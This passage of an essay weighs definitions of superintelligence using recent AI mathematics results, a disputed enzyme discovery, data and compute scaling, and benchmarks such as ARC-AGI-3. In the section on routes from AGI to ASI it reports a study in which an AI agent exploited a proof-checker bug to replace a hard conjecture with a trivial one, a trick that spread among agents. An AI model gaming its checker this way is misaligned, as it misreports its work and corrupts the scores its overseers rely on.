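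*LLM Daydreaming*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, offers two explanations for why language models haven't produced major new ideas. The first is that models don't learn from experience after training. Gwern compares them to people with amnesia who can't form new memories, and knows of no such person who has produced a major new idea. The second is that models run only when prompted, while people's minds keep wandering and occasionally find a connection between two seemingly unrelated memories.

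Gwern suggests giving models something similar. A program would pick two items from memory at random and prompt a model to find a non-obvious connection between them. A second model would judge the result, and anything good would be added to memory to form new pairs. Almost all pairs would be useless, so Gwern guesses that this "daydreaming" might multiply the cost of running a model by up to 20.

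Good estimated that a person can learn ten million statements in a lifetime. Ten million statements form about 50 trillion pairs. If a model could evaluate each pair for a tenth of a cent, evaluating them all would cost $50 billion. If one pair in a billion led to a real discovery, the result would be 50,000 discoveries at $1 million each, which is a low price for a discovery.

But if the judge also approved one worthless pair in every million, it would pass on 50 million false leads, or a thousand for every discovery, and somebody would have to test them. In medicine, each test could require a trial like the one in Albany. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof if someone writes it in the right form, so false leads waste much less effort. This may be one reason the first convincing answers to Patel's question came from mathematics.

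### Open problems in mathematics

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had instead found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, didn't know about. Finding them was useful, but it was retrieval, which one would expect from a system with a very large stock of knowledge.

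In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine reported that the solution used a branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem, and that related techniques settled other important problems within days. This fits Swanson's pattern, in which two bodies of work exist separately until something connects them. In August OpenAI announced ten more results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, TheZvi quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding all ten would cost roughly $2,000 at an existing model's prices. That price makes Tabarrok's joke that nobody had asked more plausible than it was in 2025.

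Companies don't usually announce their models' failures, so their announcements can't show how often a model succeeds. Adamczewski and Bloom ran a controlled test for the research organization Epoch AI, described in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom chose 68 open conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Five models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 and no human help. A solution counted only if the model wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

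GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. All the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five solutions. Others have since made faster progress. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 had solutions by 29 October 2026, many of them from a single OpenAI release that month.

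All five models in the test could search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. In an earlier test on other conjectures, such a library had made no difference to accuracy. This suggests that the four unsuccessful models failed mostly because they couldn't put the mathematics together. It doesn't prove that knowledge is unimportant, because the models had probably already learned from many of those papers.

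One of Astra's solutions settled a question that Erdős asked in 1931 about sets of positive whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. Both {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} have this property, but the largest number in the second set is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of $n$ such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. Astra used linear algebra, a standard tool, to show that no such fraction exists.

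Another solution proved a conjecture from 1962 about networks. Take $n$ points with $m$ links between them, and a "tree", a branching network without loops, that has $k$ points, where $k$ is at most $n$. The conjecture was that the network must contain the tree if $m$ is greater than $(k-2)n/2$. Astra's proof considers every possible ordering of the points and counts how many later points have a link to the first one. Over all the orderings, the total is exactly $2m(n-1)!$. If the tree is missing, a separate argument shows that the total is at most $(k-2)\,n!$, and therefore

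$$2m(n-1)! \leq (k-2)\,n! \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m \leq \frac{(k-2)\,n}{2}$$

A network with more links than this must contain the tree. Counting the same thing in two ways is one of the oldest techniques in the subject, but nobody had found this use of it in more than sixty years.

Adamczewski and Bloom say that solutions to open problems often arrange known ideas in a new way, and that experts need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging. They cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who describes a spectrum from copying a published solution to recombining known techniques in ways that can amount to real research. The network proof seems to be well towards the research end. Bloom thinks it will take some time to understand the hardest of the five proofs and how it relates to earlier work.

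"Only recombination" is a weak criticism in mathematics because every theorem follows from axioms that mathematicians already accept. By the logic of distributed knowledge, they knew all of Astra's results before Astra did, and Astra's achievement was finding how to derive them from those axioms.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The October release was much larger and much less controlled. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes as 372 families of related results. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, or roughly eleven for every family. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only results it considered significant, so this ratio isn't a proper success rate. Most of the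 published results came from one fixed procedure and took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time.

About 42 percent of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). For the rest, readers have to trust the model or check the argument themselves. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that OpenAI published about half of the results without full verification.

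OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected two others, and that the company revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

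If Sutherland is right, even the verified part is far more than anyone would have predicted from the two-step failures of 2024. It also weakens Gwern's first explanation, because models that keep notes during a long attempt can apparently produce new results without learning permanently from experience.

The release is weaker evidence on whether models notice connections that nobody asked about, as Patel wanted, because OpenAI gave its model problems to solve. Some mathematicians suspect that the model came up with certain questions itself, because those questions were very specific or went against what experts believed. According to Infobae, OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this. If the model did choose good questions, that would matter at least as much as the proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that Erdős's questions were as celebrated as his theorems, and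 that their own test measures only problem-solving.

### A disputed enzyme discovery

In one case from biology, a model does seem to have noticed something unprompted. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that agents running its model Claude had found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Anthropic's biologists asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents spent 21 hours searching a huge database of DNA sequences, picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them down to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme.

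The pattern resembles one that led biologists to the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but nobody has yet shown what the new system does. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that earlier researchers had already identified the enzyme. Anthropic acknowledges this and claims only to have recognized the pattern beside the enzyme.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had been studying the system for four years. He says in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that they used Claude regularly for three of those years and shared key findings with it. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* adds that he uploaded drafts of his thesis, and that his group had analysed the same 2022 experiment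 that Anthropic says its AI found on its own. Mestre worries that later versions of Claude learned from this material. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists cannot see them, and that it knew of no published description of the system.

Nobody has produced evidence that Claude used Mestre's work. If it did, the discovery was closer to retrieval, like GPT-5's ten Erdős problems, except that the source was private. Otherwise, Claude used public data to find in a day something that had taken specialists much longer. That would be almost exactly what Swanson called undiscovered public knowledge, although Mestre had already discovered it and not yet published it.

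Even on Anthropic's account, the agents did not go beyond what humanity knew, because Mestre's group already knew about the pattern. Claude therefore gets no credit for finding it under an aggregation definition, while a capability definition would compare how well and how fast each side did the work. The dispute also shows how hard it will be to tell whether an AI system has added to human knowledge when scientists use the same system for their unpublished research. A similar dispute followed OpenAI's claim in September to have solved part of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians accused the company of using their data and ideas, which OpenAI denies.

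A cleaner test would be to run the same search with a model whose training ended before Mestre first used Claude. Success would largely settle the question, but failure would prove little because the model would be weaker.

### Discoveries that keep coming

A single original discovery may be luck. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, argue that a superintelligence must be able to keep producing things that are both novel and learnable. They define both terms using an observer who sees what a system produces and tries to predict what comes next. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's expected error in predicting item $T$ after seeing the first $t$ items.

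- The output is novel if, for an observer who stops learning at $t$, later items keep getting harder to predict. For every $T > t$ there is a later $T'$ with $\ell(t,T') > \ell(t,T)$.
- The output is learnable if seeing more of it helps. For any $t < t' < T$, the error falls, so $\ell(t',T) < \ell(t,T)$.

A string of random digits fails the test because the thousandth digit is no harder to predict than the tenth, and studying the earlier digits doesn't help. A library that gets no new books also fails, because a reader who has finished them all will find nothing new. A good research field passes. For example, somebody who stopped reading physics in 1900 would find each later decade more baffling, but could catch up by studying the work done in between.

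Requiring a system to be open-ended excludes one that only stores and repeats human knowledge, however complete. It allows recombination, because each new result can combine with all the earlier ones, as in Gwern's proposal, and the supply may never run out. A program that kept inventing chess strategies people could learn from would also be open-ended, so open-endedness without breadth isn't enough for superintelligence.

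The learnability half is harder to defend as a requirement. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote in the Information Age article that a senior colleague had tried to read one of OpenAI's manuscripts on a favourite problem of his. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Lean can confirm that such a proof is correct without making it easier to learn from. A system that proved many important theorems in a form no person could follow would fail the criterion if the observers were human mathematicians, but might pass if the observer were another AI system. Most people would still call it superhuman at mathematics, and they would have more reason to worry about it than about a system that gave clear explanations.

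## What each definition assumes about scaling

Most forecasts of superintelligence extrapolate existing growth. The stock reading depends on how much human text a model can cover, while capability definitions depend on whether more computing power keeps improving performance. People who favour the sum reading often count how many copies of a model the world's computers could run. Text, computing power and copies grow at very different rates, and the supply of text has almost stopped growing.

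### How much text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. A 2024 revision with the same title moved the date to 2028, with an 80 percent chance that it falls between 2026 and 2032. The usable supply had grown because other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than books and papers do, and that a model can be trained on the same text a few times without much harm.

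| Text | Estimated size in tokens |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 trillion |
| Web pages in Google's index | 510 trillion |
| The whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 trillion |
| Usable public text, allowing for quality and rereading | 300 trillion |

The last figure could be anywhere from 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens. The largest training sets of early 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion, and training sets were growing 2.4 times a year. At that rate they grow tenfold in under three years, so the uncertainty matters less than it seems.

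Under the definition based on aggregated human knowledge, an AI company that has run out of new text to train on is close to superintelligence, even though the shortage is a problem for the company. If that knowledge means everything useful that people have published, a model that has read all of it has at least had the chance to learn it. Superintelligence in this sense could then come within reach around 2028 without any advance in reasoning.

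A model rarely learns a fact from seeing it once. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues reported in 2022 that a model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) answered about 25 percent of trivia questions correctly when around ten documents in its training data were relevant, and over 55 percent when around 10,000 were. Facts that only a few people have written down are therefore the hardest to cover, and they make up much of the difference between all human knowledge and common knowledge.

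Private text is another gap. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that messaging apps and closed platforms each hold around a quadrillion tokens. Hayek's shipper is more likely to mention a half-empty vessel there than on a public web page. Using all this text would raise serious privacy and legal problems, and at recent growth rates it would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half. Paying people to write more would not help much either. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars, and most of it would presumably repeat existing text.

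### Why more text helps less and less

Developers measure how well a model predicts text by its loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the words that actually come next. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, give the standard formula, which DeepMind published in 2022 with its Chinchilla model:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

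Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove, because people's next words are partly unpredictable. $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that researchers fit to experiments.

With DeepMind's original constants, the text term $B/D^{\beta}$ is about 0.084 for 15 trillion tokens and 0.036 for 300 trillion. Twenty times as much text lowers the loss by about 0.05, while $E$ is 1.69. The extra text could still be valuable, because loss is an average over every word and hardly changes when a model learns a rare medical fact, even if that fact matters a lot to a patient.

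Training repeatedly on the same text also has limits. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) note that web text grows by 3 percent a year while the computing power used to train on it grows fourfold. They trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on computing power. After too many passes, the models got worse at predicting new text, even though they predicted their training text well. Making the model bigger soon stopped helping, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

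Better methods recovered some of the loss. Kim and colleagues estimated that they could match the standard method's best result with about a fifth of the text by penalizing large parameter values much more heavily than usual and averaging the predictions of several models. But Xu and colleagues found that scarce text hurts large models more than small ones, which the Chinchilla formula does not predict. Both sets of experiments used less than about a millionth of the usable public text, so extrapolations from them may be unreliable.

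### Whether imitation stops at human level

Even with unlimited text, a model that only imitates people might never surpass them. Training rewards it for predicting what a person wrote next. If that person was about to make a mistake, the best prediction is the mistake, so a perfect imitator would make the same kinds of mistakes people do.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of the field of learning by trial and error, make the best-known recent version of this argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They accept that imitation reproduces many human abilities but expect superhuman ones to come mainly from a system's own experience. They claim that in mathematics, coding and science, the knowledge extracted from human data is "rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, 2025).

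Yudkowsky replied to this kind of argument in 2023 that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a textbook prints the number 8,633 followed by its prime factors, 89 and 97. The author only had to choose two primes and multiply them, but a model that predicts the factors has to factor the product. If each prime had several hundred digits, no person or computer today could do it. Similarly, a scientist reporting an experiment only has to write down what happened, but a model has to predict the result.

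A model also has to predict everybody. Given a chess position, it has to predict both a beginner's move and Kasparov's, which no beginner could do and Kasparov might not be able to do either. In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3.

Yudkowsky seems right that nothing in the training goal limits a model to human level, but his reply doesn't show that training gets much further. Few texts contain huge numbers followed by their factors, so a model that can't factor them can have almost as low a loss as one that can. Even a model that had learned to factor them would write wrong answers when continuing a weak student's homework, because the student would. Combining many people's work can raise performance somewhat, as in the chess models that outplayed the players they learned from, but it cannot correct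 mistakes that most of those people share.

Genewein and colleagues discuss a related idea, the "abstraction barrier", which their co-author Alexander Lerchner had proposed. On this view, models recombine concepts that people have already put into words but may be unable to form new ones from raw observation. They imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's, but containing only science from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that it would arrive at general relativity, since it would lack even calculus.

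This is harder than Schmidt's test with the knowledge of 1902, and it isn't clear that failing would show a weakness specific to machines. No person from before Newton could have reached general relativity by thinking alone either. People took more than two centuries to reach it, using new instruments and measurements that the model in this example doesn't get.

### Learning from results

A system can avoid the limits of imitation if it gets feedback on its performance from something other than human text. In reinforcement learning, the system tries many answers, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Human performance is not a ceiling here, because the system is rewarded for a correct proof or a faster program whether or not anyone has thought of the method before.

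DeepMind's AlphaProof, one of Silver and Sutton's examples, started with about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians and then generated around 100 million more. A program checked each step. The source of the score matters as much as the practice. If human experts score a plan by reading it, the system learns to write plans that experts like and never learns a better plan that they wrongly reject. Similarly, people who have eaten a cake can score its recipe more usefully than people who have only read it.

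When a system learns from results, its abilities no longer depend on what humanity knows. This was already true of AlphaZero in chess. A system that learned this way in every field could meet a capability definition while holding far less than the total of human knowledge. Villalobos and colleagues, whose paper is mostly about text, think models will probably need to learn from the real world to surpass human knowledge of it.

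According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, Silver and Sutton think the computing power, simulators and algorithms for such agents already exist. Their claim is convincing for games, mathematics and programming, but less so for medicine, where results take much longer. A system that learned this way would probably become superhuman very unevenly, which is awkward for any definition that requires success in virtually every field.

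Leading models now combine both methods. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year, the later stages of training, often with artificial practice tasks, have started to use as much computing power as general training on text, or more. An argument about pure imitation therefore applies less and less to the systems companies are building.

### Effective compute

Forecasts for capability definitions usually rely on effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method trains the same model with half the hardware, it counts as a doubling. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors:

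$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25$$

Each year, computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5 times, spending on hardware has grown 2.5 times, and algorithms have become 3 times as efficient. The estimate for algorithms comes partly from AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, because the computation needed to match it has fallen by about two-thirds each year. The product of the three rates, rounded down to 10, gives a factor of ten billion over a decade.

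They call this conservative. They cite another estimate, a 6-fold yearly gain from algorithms, which would raise the product to 22.5. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, researchers at the organization Forethought, estimate that the number of AI systems the world could run might grow about 25-fold a year.

| What grows | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 1.03 times | 1.2 times |
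| Training sets, on the trend up to 2024 | 2.4 times | 80 times |
| Computing power of the largest training runs | 4 times | 1,000 times |
| Effective compute, DeepMind's estimate | 10 times | 100,000 times |
| Effective compute, with 6 times from algorithms | 22.5 times | 5.8 million times |
| Number of AI systems, MacAskill and Moorhouse | 25 times | 9.8 million times |

Small errors in these rates compound quickly. If each of DeepMind's three factors were 20 percent lower, the product would fall from 11.25 to 5.76, and the ten-year total would be about 800 times smaller. Multiplying the factors also assumes that an efficiency gain measured on an old task, such as AlexNet's, carries over to tasks that no system can do yet.

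The bigger uncertainty is how much ability increases as effective compute grows. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether ability will grow in proportion to effective compute, and so exponentially, or whether each equal gain in ability will need ten times as much effective compute as the one before. In the second case, tenfold yearly growth in effective compute would produce only steady progress. No formula gives the effective compute a system needs to beat tens of thousands of experts, so even a perfect forecast of effective compute would not give a date for DeepMind's version of ASI.

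### Routes from AGI to ASI, and what could block them

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI, which could operate together and speed one another up. In one, developers keep scaling computing power, models and data. In another, they find a fundamentally different kind of algorithm, which is almost impossible to forecast. In a third, many AGIs form groups, such as fully automated companies. An AGI chief executive could in some sense talk to every employee at once, so the company would need fewer layers of management.

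The remaining route is recursive improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. They could design better software and chips, or produce tools, proofs and data that later systems learn from, much as AlphaZero learned from games it played against itself. Groups of AI systems could also improve by specializing. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had needed to grow his own food, even with every relevant book available.

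The choice of definition affects which routes are sufficient to reach superintelligence. Bostrom defines it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains, so running more copies of a human-level system would never produce it unless the whole group counts as one intellect. More copies could satisfy DeepMind's definition, which allows an ASI to consist of millions of instances.

DeepMind's paper also lists seven frictions and leaves open how serious each of them is:

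| Friction | How it could slow progress | What might counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data wall | Good training data runs out | Simulations and AI-generated data |
| Economic and natural resources | Money, chips or energy cannot keep up | Income from AI and more efficient systems |
| Limits of neural networks | Today's methods never reach AGI | New methods |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | Automated researchers |
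| Abstraction barrier | Models cannot form new concepts | Learning from raw observation, or large groups of AGIs |
| Evaluation problem | Nobody can score superhuman work quickly enough | AI systems that help with scoring |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to limits | Competition between companies and countries |

The data wall, the limited supply of human-produced training data, is most serious for the definition based on aggregated human knowledge, because AI-generated data can't reveal what people know but have never recorded. A system can meet a capability definition regardless of where its training data comes from.

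On research getting harder, Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that it takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to keep computer chips improving at their historical rate. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after about 15 months. They acknowledge that part of that growth comes from extra spending, so the wait would be longer. Artificial researchers would also need to run experiments, and adding more researchers doesn't make a chip factory work faster.

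The evaluation problem most directly affects capability definitions, because learning from results only works if the results are scored correctly. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 study of AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference. When the conjectures became too hard, one agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a conjecture for a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Training on those scores would have made the agents better at exploiting the checker rather than at mathematics, however much computing power was used.

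### Counting copies

The sum reading can seem easy to satisfy because a company can copy a model. Suppose computers can run a million instances, each about as capable as an average person, and the number grows tenfold a year. After four years there would be ten billion instances, more than the eight billion people alive. If each instance counts as one person, their combined intelligence would exceed humanity's, even though no instance had learned anything new.

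Lower prices could bring this about even without growth in spending. Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a fixed task to fall by a factor of four each year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. Cheaper copies help a system satisfy the sum reading, but they don't help it beat the best chemist in the same way.

DeepMind's standard requires far fewer copies. In one year, 300,000 expert-level copies could work as many hours as its 30,000 experts do in a decade. Eight billion copies is about 27,000 times as many, and reaching that number would take almost four and a half more years at tenfold annual growth. But to meet DeepMind's standard, the copies would have to do better work than the experts as well as match their hours.

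Hours are a poor guide to output when workers duplicate one another's efforts. A simple model is

$$Q = N^{\lambda}$$

where $N$ is the number of workers, $Q$ is their combined output and $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. If $\lambda$ is 1, twice as many workers produce twice as much. If it is 0.5, output grows with the square root of the number of workers, so 10,000 times as many copies produce only 100 times as much.

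This objection is weaker than it looks, because people duplicate one another's work too. If the same $\lambda$ applies to both sides, the copies still catch up when there are eight billion of them. Only a difference between people and copies changes the date:

| $\lambda$ for people | $\lambda$ for copies | Years until the copies match eight billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.9 |
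| 0.6 | 0.5 | 5.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Nobody knows the right values. Copies of one model share its blind spots, which should lower $\lambda$, but they can exchange information much faster than people can, which should raise it. The value must also depend on the task. If 5 percent of a project must be done one step at a time, even a billion copies cannot finish it more than 20 times as fast as one.

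The few available measurements come from narrow tasks. In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues gave a model repeated attempts at real programming problems. It solved 15.9 percent of them with one attempt each, and 56 percent when it had 250 attempts at each and only one had to be correct. Making 250 times as many attempts therefore solved about three and a half times as many problems, and this required a reliable way to recognize a correct attempt.

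Kim and colleagues averaged the text predictions of three small models. The combined predictions were better than the researchers estimated a single model of any size could make with the same training method. But each added model helped less, and performance approached a fixed limit. The researchers trained each model separately, from a different random start or with the text in a different order. Averaging exact copies would have gained nothing, because they would all have made the same predictions.

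Genewein and colleagues treat the returns from larger groups of AI agents as an open research question. They say today's groups mostly gain from working in parallel rather than from specializing. If that continues, a large group would be good at searches that divide into many separate parts, such as testing millions of molecules, but much weaker at work that depends on one long chain of reasoning.

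### Altman's remark about data centres

In February 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a forecast that resembles the sum reading. ANI's *India's leadership in Sovereign AI great to watch* (2026) quotes him as telling a summit in New Delhi that, "if we are right", data centres could hold more than half of the world's "intellectual capacity" by the end of 2028. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) omits that condition. Sharma's *By 2028, Intelligence May Shift to Data Centres* also quotes him as saying, "We could be wrong".

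Altman didn't define superintelligence this way. He said separately that early versions of "true superintelligence" might be only a couple of years away. These reports also don't give a unit for intellectual capacity, and whether the forecast is plausible depends almost entirely on the unit.

Data centres probably passed the rest of the world long ago if capacity means storing written knowledge. If it means the number of human-level minds, they would need to run more than eight billion by the end of 2028. To reach that total, they would have needed to be running about 11 million when Altman spoke if the number grew tenfold a year, or about 800,000 if it grew at MacAskill and Moorhouse's rate. Computers might well have been able to run that many instances of a leading model in early 2026, but those models still had uneven abilities, so it is hard to say how many human minds each instance was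 equivalent to.

If capacity means raw computation, the forecast looks much too early. Kurzweil estimates that each brain performs $10^{16}$ calculations per second, so eight billion people would perform $8 \times 10^{25}$. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, performs about $10^{15}$, so matching everyone would take 80 billion of them. The world's AI chips are probably equivalent to tens of millions of H100s, and even if that total quadrupled every year, it would still be far below 80 billion at the end of 2028.

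## How knowledge and capability are tested

Nobody can check Altman's forecast about data centres, because no test measures "intellectual capacity". Existing tests measure narrower things, and each suits some definitions of superintelligence better than others.

### Exams of expert knowledge

Humanity's Last Exam is probably the closest existing test for superintelligence defined by aggregated human knowledge. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released it in early 2025, with 2,500 questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities written by nearly a thousand specialists. No person could answer more than a small share of them. A perfect score would therefore show more knowledge than any individual has, but far less than all people have together.

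The leading models scored under 10 percent at first. In February 2026 Google reported 44.4 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, or 51.4 percent when it could search the web and run code.

These percentages don't show what share of expert knowledge a model has, because the organizers kept only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong. A model that could answer 95 of every 100 questions specialists wrote would score zero, because the exam would include only the other five. Some of the official answers may also be wrong. FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicts about 29 percent of the answers to text-only questions in chemistry and biology.

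About 40 percent of the exam is mathematics, so it also tests reasoning. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, is a purer test of factual recall. It has 4,326 short questions, each with a single correct answer, and a model may decline to answer.

| Model, 2024 | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 61% | 1% | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 36% | 35% | 44% |

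GPT-4o gave more correct answers in total, but a larger share of Claude's answers were correct. Only the total matters if superintelligence is defined by aggregated knowledge, although someone who relies on the answers may care more about the share. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had scored 72 percent on SimpleQA Verified, a corrected set of 1,000 questions.

A version of GPT-4o with web search scored 90 percent on the original test. Almost any model can look up a fact, so the test is nearly useless for judging what a system can do, though it remains useful for measuring the facts a model has stored.

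### Ten abilities of an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, assigns 10 points to each of ten abilities and divides those points among narrower skills. General knowledge, for example, has two points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
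| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's total is one point below the figure Fourati used in his recalculation. Graders assign the points by hand from descriptions and sample questions, so two careful graders could reach slightly different totals.

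GPT-5 could explain what the Guardian Council does in Iran, but it scored zero on storing new memories. Sample tasks for that ability include recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day or the plot of a film from last weekend. A model trained on a large part of the internet can therefore fail at something office assistants do routinely.

A score of nine out of ten for general knowledge is also weak evidence for the aggregated-knowledge reading of superintelligence. The questions cover what most well-educated people have come across, and the paper excludes "a superhuman aggregate" of their combined knowledge. It adopts Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence but offers no test for it.

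Developers can hide a model's inability to store new memories by putting everything it needs to remember in a very long prompt. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions" and argues that they fail on tasks that build up context over days or weeks. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that weighting all abilities equally understates the problem. A system that scored 90 percent for speed and zero for memory storage would get nine points for speed, which seems too many if it can't retain what it learns.

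The clear advantage of the fixed list of abilities is that developers can't pick the tests their system happens to pass. But as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out, covering many areas is different from coping with new conditions in any of them.

Comparable scores for newer models seem scarce. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published. It sorts eight of the ten abilities into "crystallized" abilities, which draw on accumulated knowledge and skill, and "fluid" abilities, which deal with new problems. GPT-5 has 33 of the 50 crystallized points and 14 of the 30 fluid points, compared with 22 and 5 for GPT-4. However, the crystallized group includes memory storage, so it combines GPT-5's best and worst results.

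### Games without instructions

Chollet wanted tests that reward learning rather than stored knowledge. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the latest one from his ARC Prize Foundation, a set of 135 small games on a grid of coloured cells. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If a typical successful person needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the AI needs $a$, the AI's score for that level is

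$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap slightly above human level. An AI that takes 100 actions where people take 10 scores 1 percent. One that takes twice as many actions as people on every level scores 25 percent, although it finishes every game. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score zero.

The claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games describes a group's score, which no single person necessarily reached. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation accepted a game if at least two of them finished it. If exactly two had finished each game, the average person would have solved 20 percent of them, though many games were easier than that. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public games.

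No leading model scored above 1 percent when the test came out in March 2026. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 percent for Astra with one set-up and 99.9 percent with another. The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
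| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard set-up, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long. OpenAI had tried similar settings in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

Astra had the same knowledge in both set-ups, so knowledge can't explain the gap. More reasoning doesn't close it either. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard set-up. The gap seems to come mostly from Astra failing to retain what it has already worked out. A person who forgot everything but a few notes after each move would also play much worse.

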